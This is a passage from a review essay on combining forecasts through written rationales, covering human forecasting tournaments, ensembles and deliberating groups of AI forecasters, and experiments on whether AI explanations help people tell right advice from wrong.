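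The first way of choosing ten people selects much better individuals but makes the mean worse, because averaging thirty forecasts had already removed nearly all the private error. The second selects people who are only slightly better, yet the mean improves. A slip such as entering 60% after writing "very unlikely" is a private error. The habit of checking how often something has happened before may protect a forecaster from an error that most of the crowd is making, and it shows up more reliably in twenty rationales than in one. Nobody has measured how the errors in the ACE data divide up, so this is only a plausible account of why the forecaster's usual quality helped more.

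The composite also scores each rationale separately, so it can't correct for shared evidence. That correction is the main use of rationales in the theoretical models. If ten people cite the same wire story, all ten can score well for using facts. A program would have to compare the rationales to detect the overlap.

### A network that reads all the justifications

In *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, Kotamraju and Blanco (2021) describe a program that does process the rationales together. They collected 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open, with 96,664 forecasts and their written justifications, and trained a neural network to answer each question on every day it was open. The network processes the recent forecasts in sequence, and the researchers could include or leave out the text to measure its contribution.

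They compared the network with a weighted vote, which answers "yes" if the mean forecast is above 50%. The table shows the percentage of days on which each method answered correctly, for 88 questions that the network had not seen in training. Each quarter is a quarter of the time a question was open.

| Method | All days | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 78.0 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 78.5 | 88.2 |
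| Network, numbers only | 78.8 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| Network, numbers and justifications | 80.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Network, numbers, justifications and question | 81.3 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Kotamraju and Blanco conclude that justifications help except in the last quarter, when the simple vote beats the network. But the second and third rows suggest that justifications helped then too. Adding them to the numbers improved the network in every quarter, and by far the most in the last one, from 81.1% to 86.2%. On this reading, the network lost to the vote in the last quarter because it handled the numbers badly, and the text made up for only part of that. The researchers note that the network had no information about how close a question was to its deadline.

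In the first quarter, by contrast, the version of the network that used only numbers already led the vote by 5.3 points, and adding justifications increased that lead by only 0.6. The network may have learned that most questions of this kind resolve "no", which would help most when the crowd is still unsure.

On the quarter of questions that the simple votes got wrong most often, the weighted vote was right on 29% of days and the full network on 64%. But choosing questions by where the votes had failed favors the network in this comparison, and a coin toss would have been right on 50% of those days. On the easiest questions, chosen by where the votes had succeeded, the network was right on 94% of days and the vote on 99%.

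Over all days, using the text improves accuracy by about two percentage points. That is a modest gain on only 88 questions, and the daily results for each question aren't independent, because a method that is wrong one day will usually be wrong the next. The measure also treats forecasts of 55% and 95% alike, so these results don't show whether the text would improve a Brier score.

The researchers also read 400 justifications from days when the network had answered wrongly. Compared with justifications for correct forecasts, those for wrong ones were more often under 20 words or symbols long (78% against 65%), more often lacked a logical argument (63% against 48%), and referred to earlier forecasts about twice as often. In ACE, however, length was unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts, and forecasts whose rationales agreed with a teammate tended to be more accurate. The difference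 may come from the choice of days, since people who follow the crowd will be wrong when the crowd is wrong. Or agreeing with a teammate who has done some research may differ from copying the average on a public website, in which case a formula derived from one setting would mislead in the other.

### Counting reasons

An aggregator could also simply count the reasons. The repliCATS project asks groups to estimate the probability that a published social science finding would hold up if other researchers repeated the study. Each participant gives a probability with reasons, sees everybody else's, discusses the differences and gives a second probability. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, the project's account of its process, explains that the organizers combine the final answers by formula so that nobody has to give in to the group.

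Track records are hard to get in this setting, because measuring how well someone estimates probabilities takes many resolved questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, therefore tried other ways to weight people's forecasts. One gave more weight to people who offered more distinct reasons. Others used the width of the range that people put around their estimate, their willingness to change their minds, and their scores on a test of relevant knowledge.

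Most of the methods did better than the plain mean or median. A couple were consistently among the best or worst, but most performed very similarly to each other, even though they used very different signals. The choice of signal therefore matters less than one might expect, and some signals are much easier to collect than written reasons.

The design also limits how much a count of reasons can add. Participants read and discussed each other's reasons before giving their final answers, so a good argument could already have changed everyone's forecast, and giving more weight to the person who made it counts the same argument twice. A count might be more useful where people forecast alone, though it treats five weak reasons as better than one strong reason that may be enough by itself, such as the original study having tested only twelve people.

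### When writers know that the text counts

Most of these findings come from people who had no reason to expect a program to weight their forecasts by their prose. These people also chose to write, and in ACE those who did were slightly better forecasters than average. On a scale where the average forecaster scores zero, people who wrote at least one usable rationale in a season averaged 0.06, and those who wrote ten or more averaged 0.13. If an organizer made everyone write, the new rationales would come from people unlike those in the archive, and the markers might mean something different for them.

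An archive also can't show whether the habits in the text cause the accuracy or are only signs of a careful forecaster. Karvetski and colleagues looked for evidence in ACE's training experiment, which had randomly assigned some newcomers to a course on probability. The 214 trained forecasters wrote more than the 199 untrained ones, and their rationales contained more statistics, facts and recommended techniques. But over three seasons the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13 on the same scale). The sample is small, though, and the project itself reported that training improved accuracy.

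A second problem is that an aggregator relying on comparison classes would have treated forecasters whose score depended on their reasoning as similar in skill to superforecasters. According to Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, these forecasters wrote about 21 more words per rationale, and after allowing for length, their use of comparison classes rose about as much as superforecasters' did. But their accuracy rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for superforecasters.

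These people were following training guidelines in good faith. Someone who wanted more influence over the aggregate could do far more, because the sixty descriptions are public. The forecaster in the first section who gave the budget a 90% chance because the prime minister had promised it could paste the list into a chatbot and ask for a rationale for 90% that mentions the base rate, the time remaining and the strongest counterargument. The rationale would probably get a high composite, but the forecast would be no better. Even the most heavily weighted marker is easy to satisfy because it only requires the text to match the number.

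An organizer can limit the damage by refitting the weights on recent questions. If everyone starts mentioning base rates, those mentions will no longer distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, and refitting will remove the reward for them. But the organizer then loses a useful signal, and refitting works only after enough questions have resolved. It seems safer to use the text to flag poor forecasts from newcomers, which is what it does best, and to switch to track record as soon as they have one. Someone who has only learned to write like a good forecaster then has influence for a few months at most.

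## AI forecasters that read each other's reasoning

A language model can read far more rationales than a human panelist has time for, so AI forecasters might benefit more from each other's rationales than people do. There are three ways to combine several AI forecasts of the same event. The simplest is to average the numbers and ignore the text. Another model can also read all the rationales and give a final probability, or the models can read each other's rationales and revise their forecasts, as members of a Delphi panel do. The last two methods take extra computation and often involve extra searching, so a better score does not by itself show that the rationales helped.

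### What averaging achieves without any reading

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, the system runs a language model ten separate times. Each run, or agent, decides what to search for, reasons about what it finds and gives a probability. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a randomly chosen run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of all ten forecasts scored 0.1140. The median did about as well, as did a mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts.

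These two scores also suggest that averaging more runs would help little. If each run's error has a shared part and a private part, as in the earlier panel examples, the scores imply a shared part of 0.1135 and a private part of 0.0047. Runs on the same question therefore differ from their typical answer by about 7 percentage points. An eleventh run would improve the score by less than 0.0001, and even an unlimited number would not bring it below 0.1135. The shared part includes uncertainty that nobody could remove and any mistakes that all the runs make. To do much better than the mean, a model that reads the rationales has to correct those mistakes or recognize when one run has found something the others missed.

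### A model that reads all the rationales

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early system that came close to the accuracy of human forecasting crowds. As an alternative to averaging several forecasts, they proposed having a model read the reasoning behind them, weigh it and give a final probability. Alur and colleagues tested this method and several others on their own ten runs.

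| How the ten forecasts become one | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Choose one at random | 0.1199 |
| A model reads all ten and chooses the best | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and gives its own number | 0.1168 |
| Mean, ignoring the text | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor reads all ten and can search again | 0.1125 |
| Mean, then extremized | 0.1076 |

(The random choice scored 0.1199 here and 0.1182 in the earlier comparison, so differences of this size can come from luck alone when only one run counts.)

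A model that read all ten rationales and picked the forecast it judged best did hardly better than picking at random. In the ACE archive, the text of rationales was much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. That difference may be even larger for ten rationales from the same system, which probably all look equally competent.

Letting the model give its own number worked better, but still not as well as ignoring the text. Alur and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it often gave too much weight to outliers. Suppose nine runs forecast 20% and one forecasts 70% because of a dramatic news report. The mean is 25%. A model that gives that report too much weight might forecast 40%, although the other nine runs' news searches turned up no reason to go that high.

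### A supervisor that can search again

Bridgewater's system uses a supervisor agent instead. It reads the ten rationales and looks for disagreements, such as how often similar events have happened. It then runs its own searches to settle them and gives a new probability, along with its confidence that the change is an improvement. The new probability replaces the mean only if that confidence is high.

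The supervisor scored 0.1125, which is 0.0015 better than the mean. Repeated sampling can't explain the improvement, since even averaging unlimited runs would have scored about 0.1135. But the improvement is small for a sample of 498 questions, and Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the rationales. Unlike the model that only read them, the supervisor ran searches, was told to look for disagreements, and followed a rule that discards uncertain changes. That rule alone would prevent many bad revisions. To measure the effect of searching, the researchers would have had to give both models the same instructions and rule. They would also have needed an agent that ran as many extra searches without seeing the rationales, to measure the effect of reading.

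Alur and colleagues got a larger gain by extremizing the mean forecast, which doesn't require reading any reasoning. They used a standard correction called Platt scaling, which here works like the extremizing formula given earlier, with a = 1.73, and turns 70% into 81%. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about four times the supervisor's improvement. They report the same score for their complete system, which includes the supervisor. If both figures are right, the supervisor added nothing measurable once the forecasts had been extremized.

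### Models that read each other and revise

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested the third method on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. Groups of three models first forecast separately. Each model then read all three forecasts with their reasoning, criticized them and gave a new forecast. Some groups mixed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others were three copies of one model. In half the conditions every model received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part of it.

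The researchers scored the group's median by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different parts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
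| Three copies | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Different parts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Reading helped the mixed groups a little. An improvement of 0.020 is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60% to 61.2%. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for the four tests. Still, the mixed groups improved by about the same amount in both conditions, while the copies got slightly worse in both.

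Schneider and Schramm expected the largest gain where each model was given different information, because the models would then have something to pool. But the information did not significantly improve even the models' first forecasts. It consisted of short summaries of Metaculus comments, which may have left out whatever was useful. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI forecasters pool evidence by reading each other's rationales, which is the main benefit that the theoretical models predict.

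*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a larger gain. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, forecast 44 results of the 2026 soccer World Cup before the games took place. The models had no access to news, and their training data ended about a year or more before the tournament. After forecasting alone, they chatted in groups of three until they agreed. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the models' first answers on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016), and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Polymarket's prices.

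The discussions may only have made the models more confident. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues scored the probability given to the market's favorite, and favorites won 35 of the 44 events. If a forecaster had given every favorite 65%, going up to 70% would have improved the average Brier score by 0.012 without any insight into particular teams. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge, saying 60% when 85% would be right, for example, so moving the average of the first forecasts further from 50% might have worked as well as discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand's team compared the discussions only with plain averages.

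### Separating reasons from a second look

A model that revises its forecast after reading others' rationales has also seen their numbers and had another chance to think. Another chance to think is not enough by itself, because the groups made up of copies of a single model went through the same procedure as the mixed groups, with just as much extra computation, and did not improve. But the mixed groups also saw more varied numbers, and Schneider and Schramm had no groups that exchanged only numbers, so their study can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the numbers.

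Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues included such a condition, though in a task that was not forecasting. For each of 14 photographs, the same three small models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar. Some saw the other two models' estimates and revised their own once, while others held a discussion. Seeing the numbers made the estimates more accurate, and discussion made them about a quarter of a standard deviation more accurate still (p = 0.0014). When three copies of one model held the discussion, their answer was no better than the average of their first estimates.

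This is the best available evidence that models benefit from each other's words, and not only from the numbers or the extra computation. But the discussions could last ten rounds, while the models that saw only numbers revised once, and extra rounds may help models that disagree even if they don't help copies of the same model. The messages also averaged only seven words, because the researchers wanted to imitate a human chat. That is enough to point out that the jar is wider than it looks, but a forecasting rationale contains much more, and the experiment doesn't show whether models would use the rest well.

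Outside forecasting, *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, giving both the same tools and counting their computation in the same way. At most one of the six team designs had a higher average score than the single agent. The other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points and used more computation for the accuracy they achieved. All the agents used GPT-4.1, now an old model, but the result is a good reason to distrust any comparison between a team and a single agent that had fewer resources.

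A conclusive experiment would test the same mixed group of models under four conditions. In three of them, the models would reconsider their first forecasts alone, with the others' numbers, or with the others' numbers and rationales. The fourth would be an extremized average of first forecasts that cost as much to produce as each of the other conditions. None of these studies included all four.

### Choosing forecasters by track record

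Metaculus's bot tournaments show how much an organizer can achieve without reading any rationales. In Wilson's summer 2026 results, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, nearly matching the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08. On yes-or-no questions, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. The full team's score means that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did (for example, 53% instead of 60%). For the ten best bots, the difference was only 0.3%.

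Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports spring season results for teams of intermediate sizes. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, so the ranking was not fitted to the questions used to compare bots with professionals. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, performance declined until it leveled off at about 50 bots.

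We can roughly compare these gains with the gain from reading, since both measures use the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Schneider and Schramm found that reading improved log loss by 0.020, which equals 2 points on Metaculus's scale. Going from one bot to a small team gained about 2.5 points, and choosing the ten best bots instead of using all of them gained almost 12. The last comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because nobody who knew the bots' records would use all 274. Still, an organizer who has those records should use them to choose bots before paying for models to read each other's rationales.

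The best team of forecasters is not always made up of the most accurate individuals. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, drawing on five models and using at most three forecasts from each. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained to forecast and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so the exact figures may not hold on new ones.

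Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, where the forecasters in each group had answered more than 1,000 of the same questions or parts of questions. They then combined pairs of forecasters using weights learned from separate data. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster. Adding more models did not reliably help. Each group had about 70 pairs, so it isn't surprising that some did well, and picking a good pair in advance would be harder than finding one afterwards.

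If one model is far ahead of the others, combining their forecasts can make the result worse. In a tournament on the success of new business ventures (*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro alone beat every combination of models, including those of the three best models and of all 20. Google's small model alone also beat the groups that discussed the World Cup. But when the same three small models judged scientific papers, Anthropic's was the best, so a forecaster would need the models' track records on a task to know which one to rely on.

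### Errors that copies share

Copies of a model share training data and habits, and they often read the same search results. Models from different companies can also share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the earlier formula for experts with overlapping information, three equally accurate forecasters with errors this similar are worth only 1.2 independent ones, and adding more such forecasters could never raise that above 1.3.

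This overstates the problem, however. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome, which is enough to correlate them. Suppose half of the questions resolve "yes", and two programs choose their forecasts randomly and independently, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though the programs share no mistaken beliefs.

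Spiro reports individual Brier scores of 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183 for the three models. Together with the correlations and average errors, these imply a score of about 0.150 for the mean of the three forecasts. The models therefore differed enough for their mean to beat the best of them, but its score would still have been far worse than the Metaculus community's 0.084. All three models overestimated probabilities on average, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so their mean would still have been too high by 11.

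A model that reads the rationales may not notice such a mistake, because a rationale lists the considerations that its forecaster thought of, and a shared error often lies in something that none of the forecasters thought of. Suppose that, in the invented question about whether a parliament will pass its budget by June 30, the country changed its rules after the model's training data ended, and a budget now needs three fifths of the votes. Ten copies might write about party discipline, past budgets and the finance committee's schedule, and all of them might assume, without saying so, that a simple majority is enough. A supervisor would find ten different arguments for 80% and no disagreement to investigate. If the supervisor were another copy of the same model, it would probably make the same assumption.

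Different arguments can therefore make forecasts look more independent than they are. Aitchison and colleagues found correlations between the models' probabilities, and note that the reasoning behind those probabilities may differ. If three models tend to give 70% for the same underlying reason but justify it differently, a reader who treats the three rationales as separate evidence will become too confident. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, readers can correct for shared evidence because every rationale lists it. Readers can't correct for a shared habit or assumption that no rationale mentions.

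Some designers therefore try to make the forecasts differ before anyone combines them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system in which one agent splits the question into several angles, other agents each research one of them, and a final agent reads their reports and gives the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which agents given different evidence were less likely to go along with the others, and revised their forecasts more substantially, than agents given the same evidence. In the budget example, an agent assigned to research the voting rules would have a good chance of finding the new threshold, and its report would give the others a reason to change their forecasts.

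## Experiments on whether AI explanations inform people or persuade them

People who rely on an AI's forecasts usually can't redo its research, so they have to decide each time whether to accept its answer. An informative rationale would make them accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, while a merely persuasive one would make them accept both more often. Researchers have studied the difference mainly with quiz questions and classification tasks, because they know the right answers in advance.

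### A measure of calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A simple measure is the share of right advice people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. In this invented example, people choose between two options after seeing a recommendation from an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference | Accuracy |
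|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 68% |
| With explanations | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 72% |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |

Without explanations, people get 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the questions right by following right advice and 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 68%. The explanations raise their accuracy by four points, to 72%, even though they make people worse at telling right advice from wrong. People would get 80% right if they always followed the AI.

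With a less accurate AI, the same explanations would lower people's accuracy. They make people follow right advice 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice 20 points more often, so they help only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If it were right half the time, people's accuracy would fall from 65% to 60%. The effect of explanations on accuracy depends heavily on which AI the researchers chose.

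To beat an AI that is right 80% of the time, people have to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate they reject right advice, because they receive four times as much right advice. In the first two rows of the table, they reject wrong advice at only twice the rate.

The measure also partly reflects what people already know. Someone who ignores the AI and gets 60% of the questions right would typically agree with 60% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, a difference of 20 points. To find out what explanations add, researchers need a second group that sees the same advice without them. Some researchers count only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

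A probability of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so experiments on forecasts need a different measure. Researchers could compare how far people move toward the AI's forecast when it turns out to be closer to the outcome than their own, and when it turns out to be further away. But even an ideal reader would often move in the wrong direction. If 70% is the best possible forecast, the event will still fail to happen 30% of the time, and readers can't tell from any rationale which times those will be. We should therefore expect a smaller difference between the two cases than on questions with known answers.

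### More reliance on right and wrong predictions

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student had passed a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw nothing else. The other three groups also read an explanation that GPT-4o had been asked to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on the group. After each of their 20 answers, people learned whether they had been right.

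The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. The increase was just short of statistical significance for persuasive explanations and smaller for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that people who read explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and that the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones.

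Following a fairly accurate AI more often should have raised accuracy a little. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both right and wrong advice 5 points more often, their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 40 people per group on each task could easily miss an effect of that size. So the explanations may have helped slightly, but only by making people rely on the AI more. There is no sign that they helped people notice its mistakes. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw its predictions alone or with neutral explanations, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, though this difference could be due to chance.

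The result fits earlier research on simpler explanations, such as lists of the facts that most influenced a prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people often made no better decisions with such explanations than with the prediction alone.

### Explanations that readers can check

An experiment with law-school admission questions had a very different result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four wrong. They divided the students into four groups of 20 and paid them for each correct answer.

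| What students saw | Students right when the AI was right | Students right when the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations made students more likely to accept its right answers and also more likely to correct its wrong ones. Mere persuasion would not have this second effect. The students who read them were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. (We can't calculate the difference measure exactly from these figures, because a student could reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.)

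The results probably differ from those for the income and exam predictions because readers can check a logical argument on the page. If the AI's argument relies on all the members of a committee having voted, a student can check the passage and see that only most of them did. But nothing in a table of facts shows whether a student with two absences will pass. Most of a forecasting rationale is more like the exam prediction. In the budget example from the first section, a reader could check the deadline and count how often past budgets were late, but couldn't check whether the governing coalition will hold together until June.

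This explanation is plausible but untested. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but they warn that their studies differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. Students could also check the experts' explanations, yet these helped much less than the AI's. Since the AI gave only four wrong answers, a couple of unusually clumsy explanations could account for much of the improvement in correcting its errors. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and error correction, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

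Other evidence on similar questions is less favorable. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which an AI's help improved people's accuracy on law-school logic questions by 10%. When the researchers made the AI's answers equally likely to be right or wrong, people did 4% worse than the AI alone.

Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing picture in a pattern. Among 100 students, those who worked alone solved 24.6%, and those who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it. Adding explanations to the answer did not significantly improve their results. Students who read the AI's written explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. This correction rate was the lowest of any group, though the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical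 significance.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence changed little, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

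### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right, based on what the model had written. They then calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. For people who simply follow or reject advice, this score equals 50% plus half the difference measure, so a difference of 30 points corresponds to a score of 65%.

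People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 75% and 78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were reliable, and most of it did not reach readers through the explanations.

A second experiment varied the length of the text. People read a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (about 24 to 34 words), or only a statement of confidence in the answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). The longer the text, the more confident people were in the answer. But longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence. The raters in the ACE tournament had a similar preference for length.

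Most of these people didn't know the subjects well enough to catch mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Extra text may also reassure AI readers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for non-expert readers, so their results are about models rather than people. In the first of five experiments, the models saw a computer program's forecast of a household's weekly electricity use and judged which of four ranges its error would fall in. They chose correctly 41.7% of the time when given data on how the program had reached its forecast and how accurate it usually was, and 39.2% of the time when also given a written explanation. The difference could easily be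 due to chance.

This result alone doesn't show much, because the task may have been too hard for any explanation to help. Someone who always chose the most common range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the models were in any condition. The other experiments are more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues report that the presence of an explanation, rather than its content, raised the models' confidence. Explanations also made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts when the input was unlike the forecasting program's training data. This could be a problem for supervisor models like the one in Bridgewater's system.

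### AI assistants for human forecasters

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment on forecasting. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar-ruble exchange rate. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant while they worked. One group had GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and a second had GPT-4 Turbo instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

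The poor assistant was much less accurate than the good one when the researchers asked each for its own forecasts. For migrant arrivals, the good assistant's forecast was 20% too high and the poor assistant's was 471% too high. Yet both assistants appeared to help. The table shows the average error of individual forecasts and the error of each group's median forecast, scaled to make the six questions comparable.

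| | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The Bitcoin question was about the network's computing power, which many people seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. People with the poor assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. The researchers decided to analyze the other five questions separately only after seeing the data, but the confusion is a good reason to do so. On those five, people with the good assistant did significantly better than those with the poor one, and both groups did better than the control group.

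Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a rough figure improves on their guess. The poor assistant's forecast for flights was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Its forecast for the ruble was 70% too high, and its users did worse than the control group on that question. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no group received the numbers without the reasoning. It also had no group that worked without AI.

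The last row of the table shows a risk for anyone who combines forecasts. Individual users of the poor assistant were more accurate than the control group on average, but their median was less accurate. The assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions, so it pushed its users in the same direction, and taking the median could not remove this shared error.

No published experiment appears to have given some people an AI's probability for a future event, given others the same probability with a written rationale, and scored both groups' forecasts. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether AI rationales help the people who rely on them. It would also need a third group that reads an equally long text with no useful content, to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of reading more.

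The closest experiments involve statistical forecasts. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) had about 230 people review a program's 14-day sales forecasts for food products and adjust them if they wanted to. One group saw only the forecasts. A second also saw charts of the parts that made up each forecast, such as weekday and holiday effects, and a third could adjust those parts separately.

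People who saw only the forecasts changed 86% of them, compared with 78% and 62% in the other two groups. In all three groups, the final forecasts had errors that were on average 5% to 8% larger than the program's, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Showing people how the program worked made them interfere less but did not make their changes more useful. They also had little reason to leave the forecasts alone, because Feddersen paid them a bonus for improving a forecast and did not penalize them for making it worse. These explanations were charts, so written reasons might work differently.

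An older experiment shows that people readily accept a story about a forecast. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, showed 116 business students 30 charts of stock prices, each with a forecast and an explanation. One explanation attributed a recent rise to a new government subsidy and predicted a fall. The researchers had generated the prices artificially, so the subsidy didn't exist. The students who rated the explanations still gave them an average rating significantly on the helpful side.

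Students changed 27% of the single-number forecasts when they found the explanation helpful and 55% when they found it misleading. Their final forecasts were also more accurate when they found the explanation helpful, but the explanations were invented, so they can't have contained any information about the next price. The students may have done better because they changed fewer of the program's forecasts. The explanation's length and confident wording affected only how students adjusted the ranges that came with the forecasts. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lawrence and colleagues that did compare computer forecasts with and without explanations. When forecasts came with an explanation, people accepted them more often and were more confident.

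### Arguments for wrong answers

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by having an AI argue for answers they know to be wrong. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) did this with common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private (the intended answer is the bedroom). People read an argument by GPT-4o for a single answer, against it, or both, then rated how plausible that answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One argument against the bedroom was that many people share theirs.

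These arguments contain no new evidence about the situation, so an ideal reader would have little reason to change a rating. But arguments in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. They also slightly lowered the ratings of right answers, possibly because arguing that something obvious is "plausible" makes it sound less certain. Arguments against lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point.

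The next table shows how much higher people rated right answers than wrong ones, calculated from the averages Palta and colleagues report for two sets of questions.

| Arguments shown | Social situations | General common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
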